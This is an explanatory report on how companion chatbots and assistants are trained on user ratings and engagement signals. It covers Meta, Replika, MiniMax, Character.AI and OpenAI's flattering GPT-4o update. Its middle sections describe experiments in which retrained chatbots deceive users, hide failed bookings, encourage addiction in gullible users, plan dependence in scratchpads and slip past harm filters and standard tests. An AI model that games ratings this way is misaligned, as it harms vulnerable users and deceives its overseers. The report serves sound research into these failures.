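Nie and colleagues say that their models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics." However, the training calculation does not include breadth or depth, because a week of someone's activity gives no usable gradient for adjusting a model's weights. Reinforcement learning instead uses annotators' judgements of what is engaging, and p(continue), which is based on user behaviour, helps choose the fine-tuning examples. Engagement is still the stated goal of training and the test of each release.

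The team also used A/B tests to choose between training methods. GRPO replaced the earlier method after raising breadth by 1.52%. Another test compared two models that started from the same weights. The one that went through reinforcement learning on chats with the latest model scored 10.6% higher in depth than the one that used chats with older models. That is good evidence that this stage of training affects how much people chat. Nie and colleagues do not report how the two models' replies differed, so the gain could have come from wit, warmth or pressure.

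### Flattery, attachment and goodbyes at Meta

Flattery comes up once in the report, as a flaw in thumbs-up data. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so a model trained to predict the thumbs-up favoured these pleasantries. Nie and colleagues liken this to the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Users of Meta's apps evidently rate replies as they leave, and their ratings seem to favour a polite goodbye.

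The p(continue) signal favours the opposite because, as with Chai's continuation label, a plea that draws an apology within ten minutes counts as a success. Meta combines the two signals when it ranks fine-tuning examples but has not published their weights, so it is unclear which has more influence when a user says goodbye. The preference model matters more than either signal, and its scores depend on annotators who are not trying to leave the chat themselves. They might find a dramatic plea more engaging than "sleep well", or they might find it tiresome. Nie and colleagues report no comparisons of farewells.

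They also found that users often ignored a clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the answer that followed, which trained the predictor to favour wordy replies over questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor could predict the reaction from the topic alone, regardless of the reply. For these reasons, and because of V12's failure, the team kept user signals out of the reward for reinforcement learning. Another group at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), propose aligning models directly to signals from production users with a reward model called P[Love], although they note that such feedback is sparse and occasionally adversarial.

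The CharacterFlywheel team tracked about a dozen features of the replies. The share with positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8, while preachy replies became rarer and cooperative ones more common. Nie and colleagues present all three changes as improvements. They may be, but a chatbot that had stopped contradicting its users would produce the same figures, and none of the tracked features shows whether a reply agreed with something false or unwise.

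The team trained against overlong replies, cut repeated phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" by 60%, and monitored for excessive emoji and formatting. Its monitoring can count any phrase that staff specify, such as "I feel like", in both accepted and rejected replies, so they could easily add clingy phrases such as "don't go".

One CharacterFlywheel experiment suggests that the reward is not responsible for every bad habit. The researchers removed all emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so emoji could not affect the score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the conversation history, since language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns. Clinginess could spread in the same way, because a character that has pleaded once in a chat may plead again even if training never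 rewarded pleading.

Nie and colleagues say the product exists for "entertainment, social connections and well-being" and cite research on the harms of AI companionship. They do not report measuring well-being, emotional dependence, regret or what happens when a user tries to leave. The safety checks follow the standards for Llama 3.1 and add reviews of characters and messages, but Nie and colleagues do not mention attachment among the risks covered.

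### Replika and the upvote

By 2021, Replika was training its chatbot to earn better ratings from users. In his slides *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Replika engineer Denis Fedorenko explains how the company replaced OpenAI's GPT-3 with its own model. Replika judged candidate models by its target metric, the share of upvotes they received from live users. To raise that share, the engineers fine-tuned their model on past GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted.

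This can encourage flattery even without reinforcement learning. Suppose half of a model's replies agree with the user, and users upvote 90% of those replies and 70% of the others (invented figures). Agreeing replies would then make up 56% of the upvoted examples, and a model that copied those examples faithfully would agree at the same rate. Repeating the process with the new model's replies would raise the figure to 62%, and a third round would raise it to 68%.

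In an undated blog post, Replika acknowledges that its voting system "can cause the model to prioritize likability over accuracy" and that the model may start agreeing with users too much. According to the post, if someone types "I'm not good enough", Replika may agree instead of offering comfort, because it takes the words literally.

That admission is the clearest statement by a companion company that ratings taught its chatbot a form of sycophancy, but the company published no measurements with it. The post also says that, as a safety fix, staff wrote several hundred example answers on subjects such as racism and abuse, partly to make the chatbot "stand up for itself more". A/B tests suggested that these answers worked reasonably well in short exchanges.

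Users can also mark a message as loved, funny, offensive or meaningless, and Replika tells them that feedback helps their companion learn. During some chats the app asks, "How does this conversation make you feel?", and Replika says the answers (better, the same or worse) help train the AI. These answers come closer to measuring a user's interests than a message count does, but they cannot capture later regret because the app asks during the conversation.

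None of these documents describes training on session length or retention. The Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* review found no specific statement in the company's privacy policy of how much personal chat information goes into training.

### MiniMax and the proxy users

The Chinese company MiniMax develops Talkie and its sister app Xingye. According to MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of three years' work on role-play models, until mid-2024 the company relied on A/B tests that measured how long users stayed with the app, how long they chatted and how many turns they took. The tests could take more than a week, and long-standing users often rejected a better model because their character no longer sounded like itself.

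MiniMax now collects preferences from a large team of annotators who use the app as "proxy users". It records their likes, dislikes and requests for a different reply, along with session length and number of turns. It filters these signals, trains the model on them with reinforcement learning, and stops early when the replies become less varied.

MiniMax filters the signals because models trained on raw turn counts, session length or likes drifted towards controversial or "clickbait" content, or towards bland, uniform content. This agrees with Pang and colleagues' results on BlenderBot. MiniMax publishes no figures for this drift.

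Its analysis found that session duration predicted satisfaction well and turn count predicted it less well. That result may not carry over to ordinary users, because annotators chat as a job and do not lose sleep to long sessions. An ordinary user's session might be long because they stayed up until three with a character who seemed hurt.

MiniMax also reports that Talkie users retry most at turning points such as a confession of love, in search of the "perfect moment". Some retries therefore come from the most absorbed users, although Chai treats a retry as a sign of a bad reply. A model trained to avoid retries might learn to write those scenes cautiously.

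MiniMax attributes long-term retention to a "stable emotional connection" and openly describes deepening that connection as a way to keep users: "We continuously deepen emotional bonds while providing new stimuli." It presents this as a strategy and doesn't describe rewarding the model for intimacy.

MiniMax's internal benchmark also penalises "AI Silence", a reply that consists only of narration and gives the user no "hook" to answer. A reply in which a character quietly turns off the lamp might lose marks, whereas one in which she says "Sleep well" at least includes speech. Elsewhere, MiniMax criticises models that let characters keep chatting after they have said goodbye and parted. Its own model skips ahead with a line such as "Three hours later..." The example concerns a goodbye within the story, but if the model did the same when a user said good night, the new scene would give the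 user something else to answer.

### Character.AI and what it leaves out

Character.AI has let users rate replies from one to four stars, but it does not appear to have published how those stars affect training. A Blockchain News summary of the company's work on its Kaiju models mentions "reinforcement learning based on user feedback" as part of safety and alignment, without specifying whether that feedback is stars, retries, reports of offensive messages or something else.

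According to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, Character.AI designed Kaiju for engaging conversation at low running cost, and moved towards building on open-source models in 2025. In August 2024 it had already announced that it would make more use of other firms' models, which would free more resources for post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (quoted in Willison, 2024). Character.AI therefore chose to invest in the stage where ratings would matter most.

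The company also experiments on live users. When 404 Media asked about complaints that characters had changed, a spokesperson said it had made no major changes but was "always running tests on feature tweaks", and that some users might have been in one. The spokesperson did not say what the tests measured.

### Who trains on what

The companies' own accounts differ most in whose reactions they count:

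| Company | Users' behaviour | Users' ratings | Paid annotators or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Writing again within ten minutes helps choose fine-tuning examples | Thumbs-up reactions, for the same purpose | Main reward for reinforcement learning |
| Chai | Main training signal in 2023: continuing and not retrying | Stars, in experiments | Rejected as the main guide to engagement |
| Replika | No training use disclosed | Upvotes and downvotes, for fine-tuning | Staff wrote a small set of safe answers |
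| MiniMax | Formerly used to compare versions; no current training use disclosed | No training use disclosed | Annotators' ratings and behaviour in the app are the training signal |
| Character.AI | "User feedback" of an unspecified kind | Collects stars; training use not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Companies may do more than they disclose. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, an engineers' guide by binghe2727, describes reward models that predict whether a user will return the next day or week, and suggests weighting several rewards to maximise seven-day retention. The guide calls retention rewards experimental and names no company, so it is evidence that engineers have considered training a chatbot on retention, but not that any companion app does so.

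## An experiment in training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Companies that train chatbots on user signals have published a lot about how the training affected engagement but very little about how it affected the replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a safety-trained chatbot, trained it further on ratings from simulated users, and tracked how its replies changed from round to round.

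The retrained chatbots encouraged drug use, lied about failed bookings and agreed with extreme political views. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, which means winning good ratings by influencing the person who gives them instead of serving that person. They call users "gameable" if they can be led to give good ratings to harmful behaviour.

### The training loop

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The researchers trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. Unlike direct preference optimisation, KTO doesn't need pairs of replies to compare, so it suits an app whose users usually see one reply and either like it or don't.

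Each round of training had five steps:

1. The current chatbot responds to a batch of new situations, 160 per environment in most runs.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers rank the conversations by rating. The top sixteenth count as thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth count as thumbs-down, and the rest drop out. Of 160 conversations, that leaves 10 of each.
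4. KTO adjusts the chatbot's weights in one pass over these examples.
5. The adjusted chatbot starts the next round.

The rating in step 2 is an average over all the scores the simulated user might have given, weighted by their probabilities:

rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

If the simulated user has a 70% chance of giving an 8 and a 30% chance of giving a 6, the rating is 7.4. The researchers used this roundabout method because language models were very bad at following an instruction to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally.

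The researchers trained the chatbot until its ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the highest-rated version, which is the one a company would probably ship. In early experiments, they had instead fine-tuned the chatbot on its best-rated conversations, much as Replika did with upvoted replies. This produced similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably.

### What the chatbot learned in each setting

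Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four settings with 28 sub-settings between them.

| Setting | Sub-settings | Chatbot turns | What won high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12, including gambling, violence and social isolation | 1 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 4: flights, hotels, restaurants, events | 2 | Not mentioning an error | To lie, or to talk the user out of booking |
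| Advice on actions | 8, including smoking and neglecting medication | 2 | The user trying the harmful thing and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 4 ideologies | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could take medication from work, sell it, and replace it when she won. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to monitor the inventory so that nobody would notice.

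In the booking setting, the chatbot's search for a ticket always failed, and the user could not see this. The chatbot tended to get poor ratings when it admitted the error. After training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. Its instructions said that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, which may have made it easier for the chatbot to learn to lie.

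For advice on actions, a model estimated how likely the user was to take the action after reading the chatbot's reply, and a random draw with that probability determined whether they did. The share of users who took the harmful action rose sharply during training. In the other three settings, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored how harmful or deceptive the replies were.

Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations, and KTO can only learn from replies that the chatbot happens to produce. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up small differences between replies that are all acceptable at first. If a reply that mentions one risk gets a slightly better rating than a reply that mentions three, the next round starts from a chatbot that mentions fewer risks,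 and some of its replies will mention none.

### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants it to approve of their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users rated honest advice higher, and a "gameable" minority rated encouragement higher. Gameable users who were considering overspending, for example, wanted the chatbot to affirm that decision, while the others wanted it to tell them not to overspend.

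Each conversation came with notes about the user, like the memory a companion app might keep. For gameable users, the researchers asked Claude to include a trait implying that the person was gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and easy for it to convince. The notes on other users described independent people who made their own decisions.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the other 98% appropriate advice. Because the same model, after the same training, treated the two groups differently, the result is good evidence that the harm did not come from a general loss of safety training.

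Targeting follows from the ratings. Let p be the probability, judging by the conversation so far, that a user is gameable. Let G be the rating that a harmful reply gains with a gameable user and L the rating it loses with anyone else. Harmful replies raise the average rating when

p × G > (1 − p) × L.

If G and L are equal, encouraging addiction raises the average rating only when p is above one half. If 2% of users are gameable and the model can't tell which ones, encouraging addiction would lower the average. Once the notes identify those users, p is close to 1 for them and close to 0 for everyone else, so the highest-rated policy is to encourage addiction only in the gameable users.

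The word "gullible" turned out not to be essential. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers changed the clue:

- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible.
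- **No notes, only the user's message.** When the message made the difference fairly clear, the chatbot again learned faster. When the difference was hard to see, it struggled in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns.
- **Identical openings.** The chatbot could identify users only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

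In the last case, people who wanted honest advice also received harmful replies because the chatbot mistook them for someone else.

The main experiment is relevant to companion apps because its vulnerable users were people who depended on a chatbot. Companion apps encourage users to confide in a character that remembers them, so the conversation is likely to show who is lonely or easily led. Some of those users may also reward a companion that takes their side, as one of Chen and Hiniker's participants did by returning to hers. The experiment did not test any companion, but it used a record of the user and a rating that the user controls, both of which matter for companion apps.

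Some of the chatbot's written reasoning sounds even more like a companion app. The researchers told a model trained with 10% gameable users to think in a scratchpad before replying. One user had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job. When the notes described him as over-dependent, the chatbot recommended a small dose, and one reason it wrote in its scratchpad was to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy." When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise or meditation. In another scratchpad, it planned to build a strong and dependent relationship with a woman who overspent.

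Nothing in the training rewarded return visits, so these remarks can't show what the chatbot learned to pursue. They may echo the notes, which already described the users as dependent, or the instructions, which told the chatbot to keep asking why it wanted each goal. Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. More generally, they found that the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even though the training had not included any written reasoning. They call this motivated reasoning, and found only one case where thinking first changed the chatbot's advice.

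### Safety data and filters

A company might hope to keep the benefits of user ratings and remove the harm. Williams and colleagues tried two ways to do this.

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human judgements about harmless replies. This did not reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. One likely reason is that general safety examples seldom resemble a conversation with a dependent user who wants permission to gamble, so the chatbot can fit both sets of examples at once.

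The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and veto harmful ones before they could become positive examples. The researchers tried a simple instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. The filters often helped, but none was clearly the best, and combining their advantages did not work.

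In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline cases that the judge let through. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the problem, even though for booking the researchers had shown it the hidden error and told it that concealing errors was deceptive.

Filtering stopped the booking chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking. When one user asked about flights to Bali and mentioned a worry about monkeys at the temples, the chatbot planned in its scratchpad to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. This steering is harder for a judge or a user to recognise as dishonest than a made-up ticket.

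A companion app could run into the same problem if it rewarded continued chats and filtered out guilt-laden farewells. The filter could easily catch "Don't leave me", but it might miss a character who remembers a secret just as the user says good night, which may have the same effect. No one has run that experiment, but the booking result is a reason to check what replaces a banned phrase, as well as whether the phrase has disappeared. Meta's monitoring of phrases in CharacterFlywheel, for example, would detect only wording that staff had thought to list.

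### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers gave their trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. One sycophancy test has 1,070 quiz questions, each in several versions. In some versions the user suggests a right or wrong answer, and the test measures whether the suggestion changes the model's accuracy. In the other sycophancy test, the model gives feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions, and the test measures whether the feedback is kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

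Training often had no effect on the scores, even when all the simulated users were gameable. When 2% were gameable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Models given extra safety data sometimes looked safer than the original, although the data had not fixed their behaviour in therapy conversations.

A chatbot that approves of a dependent user's gambling may still answer factual questions correctly. The tests also contain none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour, so a chatbot that targets a few users will behave normally during testing. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, though here nobody planted the trigger on purpose. They found that another model can recognise overt harm in conversations like those used in training, but usually only the company has such conversations.

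A companion chatbot could also pass a sycophancy test and still be clingy. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot behaviour that encourages one-sided emotional attachment, treats sycophancy and attachment as related but distinct. A chatbot can push for a closer bond than the user wants without agreeing with anything false. And most sycophancy tests last only one turn, while attachment builds up over many.

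Williams and colleagues called for tests specifically for feedback gaming. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) partly meets this need with experiments on people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change. It covers public policy, finance and health, so it doesn't show how a model behaves towards someone who regards it as a friend.

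### Larger models

The main results came from a model with 8 billion weights, and models that small can behave oddly. The researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, and problematic behaviour increased significantly in these too. They regard the Gemma results as a lower bound because they spent less time tuning the training for those models. All of these models are far smaller and older than today's leading systems. A more capable model might resist the training better, or it might be better at working out what each user wants to hear.

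The behaviour also spread between settings, though inconsistently. A chatbot trained to give bad advice on risky actions also lied about bookings, which its training had not covered. A company therefore could not be sure that training a chatbot on ratings in one kind of conversation would not affect its behaviour in others.

### How much depends on the simulation

The most serious objection is that the researchers told the simulated users what to like. If a simulated user is instructed to want approval for overspending, approval is almost certain to score well. The experiment shows that a model learns through training to find and exploit such ratings when they exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

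Williams and colleagues accept that their environments are partly unrealistic, since booking tools do not fail every time and harmful actions do not reliably make people happier. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible circumstances, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that the 2% result matters most here because it requires only a small fraction of users to rate harmful behaviour highly. People may do so because they like having their views confirmed, rate a reply before its consequences arrive, can't see what the chatbot did, or want to provoke bad behaviour.

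That is a reasonable answer, though the simulated minority was unusually consistent. Every simulated conversation also received a rating, whereas most real replies receive none. The volume of real ratings may make up for this. Chai reported 700,000 star ratings a day in 2023, and if 2% of its users were gameable and rated as often as everyone else, they would supply 14,000 a day. Only a company could test whether a reward model would learn a separate rule for those users from such a small share.

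The researchers simulated users because repeatedly deploying models to real ones would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. As evidence from real people, they cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated them on factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues think this result probably understates what would happen with users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and so can't tailor its approach. Still, misleading an annotator about code is different from encouraging a lonely person to become dependent.

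They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. One was the suicide of a man who had been talking to a chatbot on Chai. They think the published screenshots look like their own model's replies and could have resulted from the company's engagement training. These cases are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because companion apps attract vulnerable users whether or not their makers train on engagement, and Chai had fine-tuned its model on fiction, which contains many characters who give terrible advice.

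A bigger limitation for the question of clinging is that the chatbot replied only once or twice per conversation. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the short ones. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. They may be right, but so far they have only a null result for the kind of conversation in which a companion forms a relationship.

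The reward contained no measure of retention or response to a goodbye, but it may have depended slightly on conversation length. In the booking setting, a model predicted whether the user would leave early. In the paper's description of the algorithm, the ratings for all the turns are added, but in its description of the simulated users, they are averaged. If the researchers added them, the chatbot would lose the second rating when a user left after one reply, which would give it an incentive to keep that user talking. Averaging would remove that incentive. The paper reports no attempts to keep users from leaving, and the booking chatbot's main tricks concealed an error.

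The experiment shows that training on ratings can teach a chatbot to approve of what a dependent user wants, and that ordinary checks may miss this. It supports the other suspicion about companion apps, that rewarding longer chats would teach a chatbot to hold on to the same user, only by analogy.

### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later used a different simulated audience. They trained two newer models with 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one. In one version of the training, the model learned from the message that the majority preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

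GPT-4o then checked messages about products, candidates and news stories that had not appeared in training. These are the percentages it flagged:

| Type of harm | Qwen: before | Trained on winners | Also on comments | Llama: before | Trained on winners | Also on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in election messages | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
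| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained less disinformation. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation from Qwen, from 1.66% to 4.79% of its posts.

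The link between popularity and harm is looser than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from the Llama model trained only on winning messages, while the rise came from the one that also learned from comments. Qwen's sales pitches barely became more persuasive, yet misrepresentation rose by half when it trained on winning messages. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals but not with copies trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself.

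In the study's one test on people, participants shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This supports the claim that a simulated audience can teach a model to persuade real people, but it does not test whether the model also learned to deceive them. The study supports Williams and colleagues' general point that training on approval can erode honesty, though the effects were much smaller than in the therapy experiment, where the users had asked for the harm.

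### Learning from real conversations

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had more encouraging results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million real chats with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of users' messages were explicit praise, but in 26.5% the user asked again and gave some indication of what had been wrong. In one method, the model used that message to rewrite the unsatisfactory reply and learned to prefer the new version. In the other, the researchers summarised each user's past conversations as a persona, which a reward model used to choose among 64 replies.

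OpenAI's o3 model judged the results on held-out conversations. The original Llama beat ChatGPT's actual reply 32.5% of the time, and the best trained version did so 54.9% of the time. Ten people each rated 50 replies, and they preferred the two kinds of trained model to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases.

Training on the rewritten replies raised the overall win rate by 23.4 points when a reward model had removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without that filter. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also had mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which used WildChat and another collection of chats. Training on the content of users' feedback helped with short questions written for a benchmark, but not with longer and more complex ones.

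Jin and colleagues show that training on real users' reactions need not produce a worse assistant. But their work is a weak test of feedback gaming, because a complaint that an answer needs more detail includes information about how to improve, which a thumbs-up does not. Their main evaluations also measured how well replies followed instructions and fitted the user's preferences. A chatbot that told a dependent user what they wanted to hear would score well on those measures, and a persona summary would help it do so.

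### Love reactions on a live chatbot

The closest equivalent to Williams and colleagues' experiment with real users was done at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to earn heart reactions, which users of the Meta AI assistant leave on about 0.1% of its messages. Their reward model, P[Love], learned from a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts.

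In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and a heavier weight raised it by 28%, from about 10 to about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Companion apps specialise in these conversations, so their users' ratings may be unusually easy to raise.

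Some of the changes resemble the early stages of what Williams and colleagues saw. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The team's measure of helpfulness fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavier one, and safety scores also fell. The reward model tended to penalise refusals even when refusing was right, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. It was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to limit this. They did not look for vulnerable users or test whether the chatbot treated them differently, so the live test could have missed the kind of targeting found in the simulation.

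The results suggested that the training made the chatbot less clingy. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavier one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting, and in another it repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish.

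Nie and colleagues found the same bias towards closing pleasantries in the thumbs-up data from Meta's characters. Both findings suggest that a company training only on ratings would be more likely to get a companion that ends conversations too early than one that begs users to stay. Han and colleagues also estimated that when the share of a new user's messages that received hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active 8 to 14 days after starting were 8% higher. But they suspected that the premature goodbyes would reduce engagement in the long run, which would give a company that measured retention a reason to train the companion to avoid them.

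## GPT-4o in April 2025: thumbs-up data and a flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and completed the rollout the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, staff monitoring user feedback and internal data knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

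About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and produced a model that was supportive but disingenuous. In the second, the longer 2 May post that Willison quoted, OpenAI listed the update's changes, including a reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and explained why its staff had not caught the problem. Replika's admission about upvotes included no such detail, and Williams and colleagues had worked only with simulated users.

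### What went into the update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, using a combination of scores. These reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI calls one of the scores its primary reward signal but has not explained what it measures.

The April update combined several changes that staff had first tested separately. According to OpenAI's second post, these included better use of user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. For user feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

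OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It said user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, which "likely" amplified the shift. It called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

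Those hedges are appropriate, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison between the same model trained with and without the thumbs data. The thumbs data may also have been enough to make the model flattering without the other changes. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, which suggests that only the combination was harmful, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, so they could have missed a change that made the model flattering by itself.

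It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of such data was. Willison (2025) was surprised that this was apparently the first time OpenAI had used thumbs clicks in this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years, but OpenAI's first post described teaching its models with thumbs data as a normal part of its work. The Wall Street Journal later reported that GPT-4o had also learned from another user signal. In a passage that ziyunli quotes in notes on the article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved in the training said ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side millions of times a day and the model learned from their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

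If the Journal is right, the model had already learned from one kind of user approval before the April update added a second. The earlier version that OpenAI restored would then have been less flattering but still influenced by user approval.

### How a second signal can tip the balance

A new signal can change a model's behaviour even when the old signal stays the same, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user describes a plan to leave a steady job and open a restaurant. The model could honestly point out the risks, or it could flatter the user by calling the plan brilliant.

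| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Let w be the share of the total weight that the thumbs signal carries. Then

score = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs,

which gives 0.8 − 0.3w for the honest reply and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one. The two are equal when w is one third. If thumbs carry 20% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66, and training makes honesty more likely. If they carry 40%, flattery wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely.

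The primary signal scores the honest reply higher throughout, and engineers don't have to lower its weight for that reply to lose. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and engineers add the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.6, thumbs carry 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5%, of the total weight, and the flattering reply gets the higher combined score. This is one way to understand OpenAI's remark that the changes weakened the primary signal's influence.

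The example also shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose thumbs carry 30% of the weight, so the honest reply scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. Suppose also that memory lets the model mention the user's late grandmother, who always believed in the restaurant, and this raises the flattering reply's thumbs score from 0.9 to 1.0. The flattering reply's total then rises to 0.72, above the honest reply's 0.71. Memory without the thumbs signal would not have changed the outcome, because the primary signal alone still favours the honest reply.

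Real training compares far more than two replies and shifts probabilities gradually rather than picking a winner. But the result was similar in Han and colleagues' test at Meta, where a heavier weight on heart reactions reduced helpfulness more than a moderate one did.

### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI put each new version through four kinds of checks. The first was offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The second was safety evaluations. Those that could stop a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model, and OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A model that praises a well-meaning person's bad idea would not fail either kind of test.

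Staff also tested the model by talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, while others were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

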